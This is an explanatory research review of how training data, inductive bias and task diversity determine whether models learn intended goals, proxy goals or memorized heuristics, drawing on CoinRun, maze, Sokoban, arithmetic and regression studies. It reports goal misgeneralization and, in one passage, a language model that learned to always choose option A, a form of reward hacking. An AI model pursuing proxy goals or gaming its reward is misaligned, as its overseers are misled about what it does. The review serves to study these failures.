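# How Training Data Determines Whether Models Learn General Goals or Memorized Heuristics

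## Goals, heuristics and the training data that shape them

Generalization is a trained model's ability to perform well on inputs that were not in its training data. A model can score well in training without generalizing, because its scores may look the same whether it memorizes the training cases, learns a shortcut that happens to work on them, or learns the rule or goal its designers intended. Which of these it learns depends on the model and the training method, but also on the data, including how many distinct tasks the data contain and how often each item repeats.

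The standard illustration comes from the video game CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning (trial and error, with a numerical reward for success). The character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so the agent keeps meeting new ones. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the level. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

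The agent could learn either of two rules, "get the coin" or "go right". Both lead to the same place on every training level. If the agent survives the obstacles with probability *p*, either rule earns 10*p* on average, so the reward doesn't favor one over the other. The reward is specified correctly, since the agent receives it for getting the coin and for nothing else. But when the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the trained agents mostly ran past it to the end of the level.

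Getting the coin is the *intended goal*, the one the designers want the agent to learn. Going right is a *proxy goal*, a different goal that requires nearly the same behavior in training but not elsewhere. A level with the coin in the middle is a *distinguishing case*, because the two goals require different behavior there.

A *goal* is an outcome or standard that explains a model's behavior across varied situations, including ones where the model's usual actions no longer achieve it. In CoinRun, an agent whose goal is the coin turns back when the coin is behind it. This definition describes behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) similarly treats behavior as consistent with a goal if the model performs the corresponding task well without further tuning, whether or not anything inside the model represents the goal. Several goals can be consistent with the same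 behavior, as they are throughout CoinRun training.

A *heuristic* is a learned rule tied to surface features of the input, such as "jump when there is a gap ahead". It works on the training data and fails when those features change. The line between heuristics and goals is blurry, and "go right" is a borderline case. An agent that just holds down the right-hand key has a heuristic. The CoinRun agents also got around obstacles in levels they had never seen, so it seems fair to say they had a goal, though the wrong one.

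The other pair of terms describes how a solution relates to the training examples. A *memorizing solution* depends on the particular tasks or examples in training. A *generalizing solution* implements the rule behind the data and so works on unseen cases. Langosco and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small maze whose start and goal squares stay fixed during training. An agent that has memorized the path gets stuck when its start square moves. A robust agent reaches the goal wherever the start and goal are. A third possible agent navigates competently, but to the square where the goal was during training.

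### General, intended, reused

That third agent shows why "did it generalize?" is too coarse a question. It combines three questions that can have different answers: whether the learned solution is general, whether it is the intended one, and whether the model reuses it across tasks.

Shah and colleagues give a clear example of an agent learning a goal that is general but wrong. The agent had to visit colored spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode, and during training an expert bot alongside it visited them correctly. The agent learned to follow the bot, which worked for any order of spheres. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following it and collecting negative rewards, even though its observations included those rewards. It still navigated the obstacles as skillfully as before, but it scored worse than it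 would have by moving at random.

A narrow but correct habit has the opposite fault. It does what was intended, but on too few inputs. For example, a model that learns addition from short numbers might get every short sum right but fail on numbers longer than those in training.

*Extrapolation by Association*, a 2025 study of transformers (the network design behind current language models), reports that training on a related task with longer inputs can help a model handle the main task at lengths beyond those in that task's own examples. When the main task was addition, an unrelated control task, copying the first of the two numbers, did not help in this way. The model apparently reuses some of the same learned machinery across related tasks.

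If a model uses the same mechanism for honesty in medical answers and in code reviews, fine-tuning it on examples of one will improve the other, but a flaw in one will also spread to the other. If it learned the two separately, the fine-tuning data has to cover both.

### What the data consist of at each stage

Language models go through several kinds of training, and "training data" means something different in each.

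In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, such as web pages, code and scientific papers. Almost every position in a document serves as an example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open model family pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A newer open family, *K2-Horizon* (2026), used 15 to 22 trillion for all but its smallest model, and its developers generated about 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining. Many developers now add *midtraining*, which keeps the same objective but uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts (100 billion tokens for Olmo 3). The result is a base model, which tends to continue the text of an instruction instead of following it (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026).

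*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model to imitate example responses to prompts. Olmo 3's reasoning version used about 2.27 million examples, and other models wrote most of the responses. Many of the math prompts appear 16 times with different solutions, so the number of examples is a poor guide to the number of distinct problems.

A *preference pair* is two responses to one prompt, with one marked as better. Developers can train a separate reward model to predict these labels and then use its scores in reinforcement learning, or they can train the language model directly on the pairs, as in direct preference optimization (DPO). The labels don't have to come from people. For the 200,000 prompts in its reasoning preference set, the Olmo team marked the response from a 32-billion-parameter model as better than the one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, without having anyone judge individual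 pairs.

In *reinforcement learning*, the data are prompts or environments and a way to score what the model does. The model makes its own attempts, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer, from learning with verifiable rewards, which suits math and code because a program can check the answer. Olmo 3 used roughly 100,000 prompts for this stage. In K2-Horizon, the model works in a software sandbox, uses a search engine or interacts with a simulated user, and a verifier scores the outcome.

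The order is not fixed. The largest K2-Horizon model went through reinforcement learning first and had its main round of SFT afterwards.

### What a learner favors when the data leave a choice

Data are *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when they differ in kind from the training data, not merely when they are absent from it. In another example, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten worked dialogues. In each dialogue, the model evaluates an expression such as *j* + *o* − 6 after asking the user for the unknown values. All ten expressions had exactly two unknowns, so a new expression with two unknowns would be unseen but in-distribution, while expressions with one, three or no unknowns are OOD.

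Gopher handled expressions with one and three unknown variables, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. All ten examples fit the rules "ask at least once, then answer" and "ask for whatever you don't know" equally well. A model can therefore succeed on out-of-distribution inputs, but passing one such test doesn't rule out failure on another.

When several solutions fit the data like this, the one a learner chooses depends on its *inductive bias*, which is whatever leads it to favor some solutions over others. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which learners are told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and asked for another valid string. The single example supports at least two answers. One learner guesses "3,4 -> 5" because it leans towards reasoning about numbers,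 while another guesses "3,4 -> 3" because it leans towards strings that share characters with the original.

Such a bias appeared in Langosco and colleagues' second maze experiment. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then put it in mazes that held a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The training data did not determine whether color or shape mattered. The agent went for the yellow gem in 89% of trials, excluding those where the red line was in the way. More generally, the researchers expect models to learn a proxy when it uses simpler features than the intended goal or provides feedback more often.

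*Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) attributes these biases to the architecture, the optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights) and the initial weights, and adds that matching them to a dataset is still largely trial and error. Model size also affects them, at least in small networks. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained transformers of different sizes from scratch and found that the small ones extended arithmetic to unseen cases but failed to memorize facts, while larger ones did the reverse.

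Chance can also affect how well a model generalizes. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) describes pretrained image models that learn to tell whether two shapes are the same. Five runs of one model used identical starting weights and training images, and differed only in the order of the batches. Some runs did well on all three out-of-distribution test sets, and two did much worse on all three. Five runs is a small sample, but the variation is reason enough to be wary of conclusions from a single training run.

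### Why the training loss cannot settle it

The training loss is the average error on the training examples. For a model *f* with weights θ and examples (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ), it is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where ℓ measures the error on one example. The weights enter only through the model's outputs on those *n* inputs. If two settings of the weights give the same outputs there, they have the same loss, however much they differ everywhere else. In reinforcement learning the average reward plays the same part and has the same blind spot.

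The usual precaution is to test on held-out data, which detects memorization but not a proxy goal. An agent that had memorized its route through each CoinRun level would fail on new levels from the same generator. But an agent that had learned to go right instead of to get the coin would still succeed, because the coin is at the right in the new levels too.

Language models can also learn a heuristic that fits the training data instead of the intended goal. In the training data of *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct answer to every multiple-choice question was option A. A model could score perfectly on this data either by working out the answers or by always picking A, and the trained model pursued the position. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck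 and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a model that generalizes badly. Reinforcement learning on questions under one label raised its accuracy on them from 0.40 to 0.63, while its accuracy on the same questions under another label fell to zero.

The problem also stays hidden when the training set contains only a few distinguishing cases. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) notes that when such cases are rare, an agent with the wrong goal is still close to optimal by the usual standard of average reward. In CoinRun, if 1% of levels had the coin somewhere else, an agent that always went right and always survived would average at least 9.9 out of 10. Training may still respond to those levels, but the wrong goal would be hard to spot on a training curve. Finding out which goal a model has learned therefore requires looking at the distinguishing cases separately.

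### Small networks and pretrained ones

Much of the cleanest evidence on these questions comes from small networks trained from scratch, because the experimenter knows everything the network has seen. Fine-tuning a large language model is different because the model has already been trained on trillions of tokens. Griffiths and colleagues argue that pretrained networks can have entirely different inductive biases from networks trained from scratch.

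Two studies offer some direct evidence that pretraining still shapes a model's behavior after fine-tuning. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned different pretrained models on the same instruction datasets and scored them on a range of cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgment that psychologists study in people. The bias patterns grouped by pretrained model much more than by dataset. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found something similar in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The more entrenched a bias was after SFT, the more likely it was to match the answer that the pretrained model already preferred, while shallower biases more often reflected the SFT data. Neither study is about goals, so the evidence that pretraining shapes those too is indirect.

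Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, worked out the mathematics for a very simple network. Its output is a weighted sum of input features, and each weight β_d comes from products of trained numbers. With fewer fine-tuning examples than features, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. Training ends at the set that solves

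$$\min_{\beta}\ \sum_d q_{k_d}(\beta_d) \quad \text{subject to} \quad X\beta = y,$$

where *X* and *y* are the fine-tuning inputs and targets and *q* is a cost on each weight. For small weights the cost is roughly β_d²/(2√k_d), and k_d generally grows with the weight that pretraining gave the same feature. A feature that pretraining relied on is therefore cheap to use again, and fine-tuning leans towards solutions built from such features even when others fit equally well. How strong the effect is depends on the scale of the initial weights, and at some scales it nearly disappears. The predictions held up in image classifiers and in transformers trained on modular arithmetic, which is still a long way from a modern chat model.

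Repeating an experiment on a pretrained model tests whether a result from a small network carries over. *Extrapolation by Association* did this with SmolLM-360M, a language model with 360 million parameters. Related tasks again helped each other extend to longer inputs, and the unrelated control task again did not help. But the pretrained model also extended copying tasks well beyond the training length on its own.

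## How to tell whether a model has learned a goal

The CoinRun agent seemed to have a goal because it got past unfamiliar obstacles on its way to the wrong place. But this judgment is informal, and the agent could instead have no goal, only a large stock of reactions that happen to move it rightward. Researchers have tried to develop stricter tests. Some compare possible explanations using only the agent's behavior. Others look inside the network for a plan or a goal, alter what they find, and check whether the behavior changes to match.

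### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization with a test that needs only trajectories, the records of what an agent did in each episode. They adapted it from *Agents and Devices* by Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), which describes a system as either a device or an agent. A *device* is a fixed policy, a rule that maps inputs directly to actions. Describing a system as an *agent* means specifying the reward it optimizes and deriving its actions from that reward. The test compares how well the two descriptions predict a trajectory τ.

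Since the observer doesn't know which reward or which policy to try, each description is a weighted average (a "mixture") over many candidates:

$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\rm agt}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R), \qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\rm dev}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d).$$

*R* ranges over reward functions and *d* over fixed policies. The weights η are priors, which measure how plausible the observer finds each candidate before seeing any behavior. The term p_dev(τ | *d*) is the probability that policy *d* produces the trajectory. Computing the agent term requires a model of how something that pursues *R* would act. One option is to assume it takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action otherwise, and to average over all values of ε.

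Under this definition, a policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in a new environment while p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average. Bayes' rule then gives an updated weight on each reward *R*, proportional to p_agt(τ | *R*) η_agt(*R*), which can be used to infer the reward the policy appears to pursue.

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on their three maze agents from the previous section in a 20-by-20 gridworld, assigning equal prior probabilities to agents and devices. The test gave both the robust agent and the one with the wrong goal a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. It gave a probability of only 0.067 to the one that had memorized its route and wandered at random until it reached that route. The test therefore distinguished having the wrong goal from having no goal. But the researchers scripted all three to be clear examples, so the result validates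 the formula but provides little evidence about trained networks.

### Why the priors matter

A probability of 0.067 means odds of about 14 to 1 against "agent". An observer who initially thought agents 14 times as likely as devices would have ended up undecided about the memorized route. In the clear cases, an observer would have ended up undecided only with starting odds of about 10,000 to 1 against the conclusion.

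The priors inside each mixture also matter. If the candidate rewards leave out the one the system pursues, a competent agent can look like a device. Allowing richer devices can have a similar effect. In the gridworld, a device observes only the type of cell in front of it, so it can't represent "take the shortest path to the far corner". A device that also observed its own position could store the right move for every square. It would then make the same moves as an agent with a fixed goal, and only the priors would separate the two descriptions.

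Orseau and colleagues met this problem when they considered a very general prior that favors short programs. A program can contain a general procedure for pursuing rewards, so describing an agent as a device adds at most a fixed amount to the length of the description. They suggest also penalizing devices for computing time. But if agents aren't penalized for the time they spend planning, everything may start to look like an agent, so they propose a handicap for agents to compensate. Choices like these can decide a borderline case such as their example of a thermostat, which can be described about equally simply as "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" or "keep the temperature near the setting."

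Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful priors over objectives are hard to define and that the sums quickly become intractable in large environments. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) avoids the device mixture. For a given utility function, it finds the most random policy that achieves each attainable level of expected utility. It then scores the model's actual policy by how well the best-fitting of these policies predicts it. Researchers still have to supply the utility function or search for one.

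Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such score can be objective. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might be after any cheese, that particular piece, or relief from hunger, and these goals can be divided ever more finely. In their view, a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. That seems right, but it matters less in practice, because people who design training data usually have a few specific goals in mind and can build cases that distinguish between them. They can still act on the result, even though it is relative to the goals they chose to compare.

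### Plans inside a Sokoban-playing network

Behavior that looks planned might come from something else, so it is useful to examine a model's internal computation. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid, and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban well although its designers gave it no explicit model of the game. The network has three layers, each of which keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board, and it performs three rounds of internal computation before each move.

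The researchers count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To find plans, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either probe could also output "never". These probes did far better than probes that received only the board, so the network itself must have done much of the computation needed to predict its future moves.

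The predictions form connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. The routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and in some examples the network replaces a blocked route with a longer one. The decoded plans became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps.

They then edited the plans. They built levels with a short and a long solution, where the agent normally took the short one. The edit added a probe's vector *w* for the desired class *k* to the activations *g* at a square (*x*, *y*):

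$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k.$$

The intervention added the "never" vector along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. With edits to the last layer, the agent walked the long way round in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. With random vectors of similar size, it did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively. The box edit was less reliable in the first layer, where it worked in 56.2% of cases.

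The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists mostly of examples. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, identify part of the missing mechanism in a Sokoban network. They found weights that encode how each move changes position and that extend a plan square by square. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can replace it.

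Evidence that a model plans does not show what goal it is planning toward. In Sokoban, the model earns reward by pushing boxes onto targets, and none of these experiments tests it where pursuing a proxy would lead to different actions.

### Redirecting a maze-solving network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for a goal inside one of Langosco and colleagues' networks, which had learned to reach cheese that was always in the top-right part of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

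In about 5,000 mazes where the two paths diverged, three distances predicted the network's choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps to reach it. They conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues.

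About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that roughly corresponds to the maze. By inspecting the channels, the researchers found 11 that tracked the cheese. They replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze. This changed the network's preferred move at the point of divergence in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

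In one edit, the researchers set just one of 32,768 activations, at one position in one channel, to a large positive value. The agent then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Some places were hard to steer it to, especially those far from its usual path to the corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network probably has other parts that track the cheese that the researchers didn't find.

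The edit is stronger evidence for a goal than a probe alone, because it shows that the network uses information about the cheese to determine its destination. A probe shows only that the network contains this information.

### The same tests on a language model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines both approaches to study GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model had to move through a grid, presented as text, to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change its performance, which is evidence against the model relying on simple habits such as "go up, then right".

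In grids with a key but no door to open, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt.

An agent can also fail to reach a goal because it has a poor map of its surroundings. To check for this, the researchers decoded a rough map of the grid from the model's activations. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Many errors therefore seem to come from a poor map, although with only four possible moves, some of the agreement must be chance. The causal evidence is much weaker than for the maze network. In preliminary tests, replacing activations changed the model's choices only when the researchers replaced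 them in all layers at once.

### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Examining a model's internals can also reveal heuristics. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four pretrained language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in a single step. They swapped in activations from other prompts to see which parts of the network affected the answer. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each middle and later layer, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough to account for most of the model's performance on these prompts.

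Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and slightly raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to a feature of one operand, such as whether it is even. No single neuron works out 158, but 158 fits several patterns, and the small boosts add up to give it the highest score. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", as distinct from a general algorithm or a lookup table of memorized answers.

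The researchers tested this account by switching off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on prompts that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, a larger drop than on other prompts. It didn't fall to zero because other heuristics still supported the right answer. The researchers also examined checkpoints saved during the training of another model, Pythia-6.9B. Heuristics already explained most of its arithmetic at the earliest checkpoint that performed well, and no general algorithm replaced them later.

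*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) notes that removing such neurons severely damages arithmetic but leaves many other abilities largely intact. This shows that the neurons matter for arithmetic, but not that they account for all of it. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes that its methods can't rule out exact computation, and that one model may use both heuristics and exact computation. Nikankin and colleagues add that the models they studied read a number of up to three digits as one token, which makes digit-by-digit methods harder to learn. The result also concerns older base models that answer immediately, so it doesn't establish a limit on what current models can do when they reason in writing.

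### Accurate orbits without mechanics

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used further training to test whether a transformer that predicted planetary orbits had also learned the general rule that generated them, Newtonian mechanics. They first trained the model, which has 109 million parameters, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted positions in unseen solar systems almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999 (1 is perfect).

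Their *inductive bias probe* fine-tunes a model on many small synthetic datasets and examines how it extrapolates from each. Let φ(*x*) be the true state behind an input *x*, such as the masses, relative positions and velocities of the bodies. In every dataset *D*, the outputs depend only on this state. Let m_D be the predictor that results from fine-tuning on *D*. When states are discrete and outputs are 0 or 1, the probe has two scores:

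$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big),$$

$$\text{D-IB} = P\big(m_D(x) \neq m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big).$$

R-IB is high if inputs with the same state get the same prediction, and D-IB is high if inputs with different states often get different predictions. A model that gave the same answer to everything would have a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of zero, so both measures are needed.

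The researchers used a continuous version of the probe for the orbits, and the model did poorly. It made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states. They also fine-tuned the model to predict gravitational force and searched for the formula that best described its outputs. The search produced a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. A comparison model with access to the true state recovered Newton's law every time.

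In experiments with the board game Othello, researchers took a model trained to predict the next move and fine-tuned it to reconstruct the board. It often got pieces wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Predicting the next move had only required the model to know which moves were legal. More generally, this suggests that a model may fail to learn a distinction in its training data if that distinction never affects the target output.

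In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the orbit failure partly to the way the model received its data. The original setup had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with unrelated starting representations, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbors. In a simpler task, more data improved the learned map and more bins made it worse. The researchers switched to continuous coordinates and added noise to the inputs during training. Their transformers then fitted ellipses to whole orbits, as Kepler had, when given a long context, but represented forces when given only the most recent positions. Transformers can therefore learn the mechanics, but accurate prediction alone doesn't guarantee that they will.

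### Would enough heuristics amount to a goal?

One objection is that a model with enough heuristics to do the right thing in every situation it would ever meet would, for practical purposes, have the goal. Orseau and colleagues offer a good example in the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Even without search, the network plays at a high level by pure reaction, yet "it wants to win" describes it far more simply than a list of its weights. Under a behavioral definition of goals, the network therefore has the goal of winning.

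The objection holds if the situations are limited and training is over. For example, two-operand arithmetic with numbers up to 1,000 has about a million cases per operation, and someone could check them all. The objection is much less convincing for a language model that receives open-ended requests and that developers continue to fine-tune.

The distinction between a learned goal and a bag of heuristics matters partly because the two fail differently. A model that relies on heuristics fails on scattered inputs. Nikankin and colleagues found that when a model answered incorrectly, it still used plenty of relevant heuristics, but their combined boost to the correct answer was slightly too weak. Such errors are hard to predict from the task. An agent with the wrong goal keeps its skills and fails in a consistent direction, which makes it more dangerous but also easier to expose with a well-chosen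 test.

A learned goal and a set of memorized heuristics should also respond differently to further training. Fine-tuning a model to be more honest in medical answers should also make it more honest in code reviews if both behaviors share one representation of honesty, but not if they depend on separate heuristics. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared five network architectures that all predicted legal Othello moves well. Those with better scores on the inductive bias probe also did better after fine-tuning on new questions about the board, such as which player had more pieces. The study covered only five architectures, and it tested world models, so it supports the claim about goals only by analogy.

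Real networks can fall between these extremes. The maze network represents the cheese in at least 11 overlapping channels, but it also tends to move toward the corner where the cheese used to be. Fine-tuning such a network on a narrow set of examples might change how it responds to the cheese or to the corner, but not both.

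## The number of distinct tasks in training

*Task diversity* is the number or spread of distinct tasks in training. It differs from dataset size, which is the number of examples. Many of Olmo 3's math prompts have 16 solutions each. At that ratio, a dataset of 10,000 worked solutions covers only 625 problems, and a model could do well on it by learning those problems thoroughly.

Most controlled experiments on task diversity use *in-context learning*, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers can generate as many artificial tasks as they like. They can also calculate what a network would predict if it had memorized its training tasks and what it would predict if it had learned the general rule, then check which the trained network matches.

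### Regression with a limited supply of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) ran the founding experiment, reported in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They trained small transformers from scratch on linear regression in eight dimensions. Each task is a hidden vector *w* of eight numbers. A prompt contains up to 16 pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a random vector and *y* = *w*·*x* plus noise with variance 0.25. For each new *x*, the network must predict *y* from the pairs before it.

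Before training, the researchers drew *M* task vectors from a normal distribution, and every training prompt used one of them. They drew new inputs and noise for each prompt, so only the tasks repeated. After training, they tested the network on the *M* training tasks and on new task vectors from the same distribution.

A network that had memorized the *M* tasks perfectly would use the discrete estimator (the paper calls it dMMSE):

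$$\hat{w}_{\rm discrete} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\, w^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad E_i = \sum_{j} \big(y_j - w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\big)^2 .$$

*E*ᵢ is the total squared error that training task *i* would make on the pairs in the prompt so far. The estimate is a weighted average of the training tasks, with more weight on those that fit the prompt better. With σ² = 0.25, a task whose total squared error is 2 lower than another's gets about 55 times the weight. After a few pairs, the estimator in effect selects the prompt's task from the training set.

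A network that had learned the general rule would use ridge regression:

$$\hat{w}_{\rm ridge} = \big(X^\top X + \sigma^2 I\big)^{-1} X^\top y .$$

Here the rows of *X* are the inputs in the prompt, *y* holds their targets and *I* is the identity matrix. Ridge regression finds the vector that best fits the pairs, with a pull towards zero that matters most when there are few pairs. The training tasks don't appear in the formula, so it works equally well on tasks the network has never seen.

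The discrete estimator gives the lowest possible error on the training tasks, so training favors memorization, and a network that uses ridge regression has a higher training loss than one that uses the discrete estimator. Ordinary held-out data wouldn't reveal memorization, because the discrete estimator also does well on new prompts from the training tasks. Detecting it requires a test on tasks that were left out of training entirely.

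### The threshold

The researchers first fixed the total amount of training at 128 million prompts (500,000 steps of 256) and varied the number of tasks, *M*. With up to about 64 tasks, the network matched the discrete estimator and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression and did much better on new tasks than the discrete estimator.

They then kept the number of tasks fixed and gave the network more prompts for each by raising the batch size to 512 and then 1,024. Below a *task diversity threshold* between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), the extra data encouraged memorization, making the network's predictions more like the discrete estimator's, but above the threshold it made them more like ridge regression's. The threshold was in the same place when they doubled the number of training steps instead of the batch size.

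Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network above the threshold had still memorized its tasks, only imprecisely. They built a blurred version of the discrete estimator, replacing each training task with a small cloud of similar tasks, and tuned the size of the clouds to do as well as possible on new tasks. The transformer still outperformed it. They also tested the network on tasks halfway between two training tasks. When trained on 32 tasks, it did no better on these than the discrete estimator, but when trained on 32,768, it matched ridge regression.

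The threshold rose only modestly as the problem got harder, from roughly 2¹⁴ tasks in eight dimensions to 2¹⁵ in 16 and 2¹⁶ in 32. The volume of possible tasks grows exponentially with dimension, so the network's success can't depend on having a training task close to every test task.

Weight decay is a penalty that pulls a network's weights towards zero during training. Increasing it over three orders of magnitude consistently lowered the threshold, but past the threshold, networks with more weight decay matched ridge regression less closely. Widening the network's internal representation from 128 to 1,024 numbers, with proportionally more attention heads, did not visibly affect the threshold. The researchers take this as a hint that something in the training process favors simpler solutions even without weight decay.

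### Weighing loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) develop this hint quantitatively in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They compare two predictors. The *memorizing predictor* assumes that every task appeared in training. The *generalizing predictor* assumes only that tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. In regression, these are the discrete estimator and ridge regression, respectively.

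The researchers also study a classification problem and a simpler problem with urns. In the urn problem, each task is an urn with its own mix of ball types. The network receives a sequence of balls drawn from one urn and predicts the type of the next ball. The memorizing predictor infers which training urn the balls came from, while the generalizing predictor counts how many balls of each type have been drawn so far.

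Their account treats training as if it were a statistician updating the odds between the two predictors. Let *N* be the number of training steps and *M* the number of tasks. The log odds are

$$\eta(N,M) = \log\frac{P(\text{memorizing})}{P(\text{generalizing})} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(M) \;-\; \Delta K(M).$$

ΔL is the average loss of the generalizing predictor on the training tasks minus that of the memorizing predictor. It is almost always positive, because memorizing fits the training tasks better. Each training step adds evidence for the better-fitting predictor, but networks learn less from each successive step, so the evidence grows with *N*^(1−α) instead of *N*. The constants α and γ describe how quickly the network learns.

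ΔK is the penalty for the memorizing predictor's extra complexity:

$$\Delta K(M) = \ln 2\,\big(K_{\rm mem}^{\,\beta} - K_{\rm gen}^{\,\beta}\big).$$

*K* is the length of the shortest program that implements a predictor. Nobody can compute this exactly, so the researchers estimate it by compressing the predictor's code and data and taking the smallest file size. The memorizing predictor has to store every task, so its *K* grows with the number of tasks, *M*. The exponent β sets how strongly the network favors simplicity. The memorizing predictor has probability 1/(1 + e^(−η)), and the network's output should be an average of the two predictors' outputs, weighted by their probabilities.

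Suppose, for illustration, that α = 0.5 and γ = 1, so that the evidence grows with the square root of *N*. As the number of tasks rises, memorizing becomes more complex and its advantage in loss shrinks.

| Training tasks | ΔL | ΔK | η after 10,000 steps | η after 100,000 steps | Steps until η = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 0.5 | 5 | 45 | 153 | 100 |
| Intermediate | 0.1 | 20 | −10 | 12 | 40,000 |
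| Many | 0.05 | 40 | −35 | −24 | 640,000 |

A positive η favors memorizing and a negative one favors generalizing. With few tasks, the network memorizes almost at once. With an intermediate number, it generalizes after 10,000 steps, but by 100,000 steps memorizing's small advantage in loss has added up to more than its complexity penalty, and the network memorizes instead. With many tasks, it is still generalizing when training stops.

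An experimenter who compares the three networks after 100,000 steps will find a task diversity threshold between the second and the third. One who follows the second network over time will see *transient generalization*: the network handles new tasks for a while and then loses the ability, even as its training loss continues to improve. (In grokking, a subject of the next section, generalization comes after memorization.)

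Setting η to zero gives the step at which the balance tips:

$$N^* = \left(\frac{\Delta K(M)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(M)}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)} .$$

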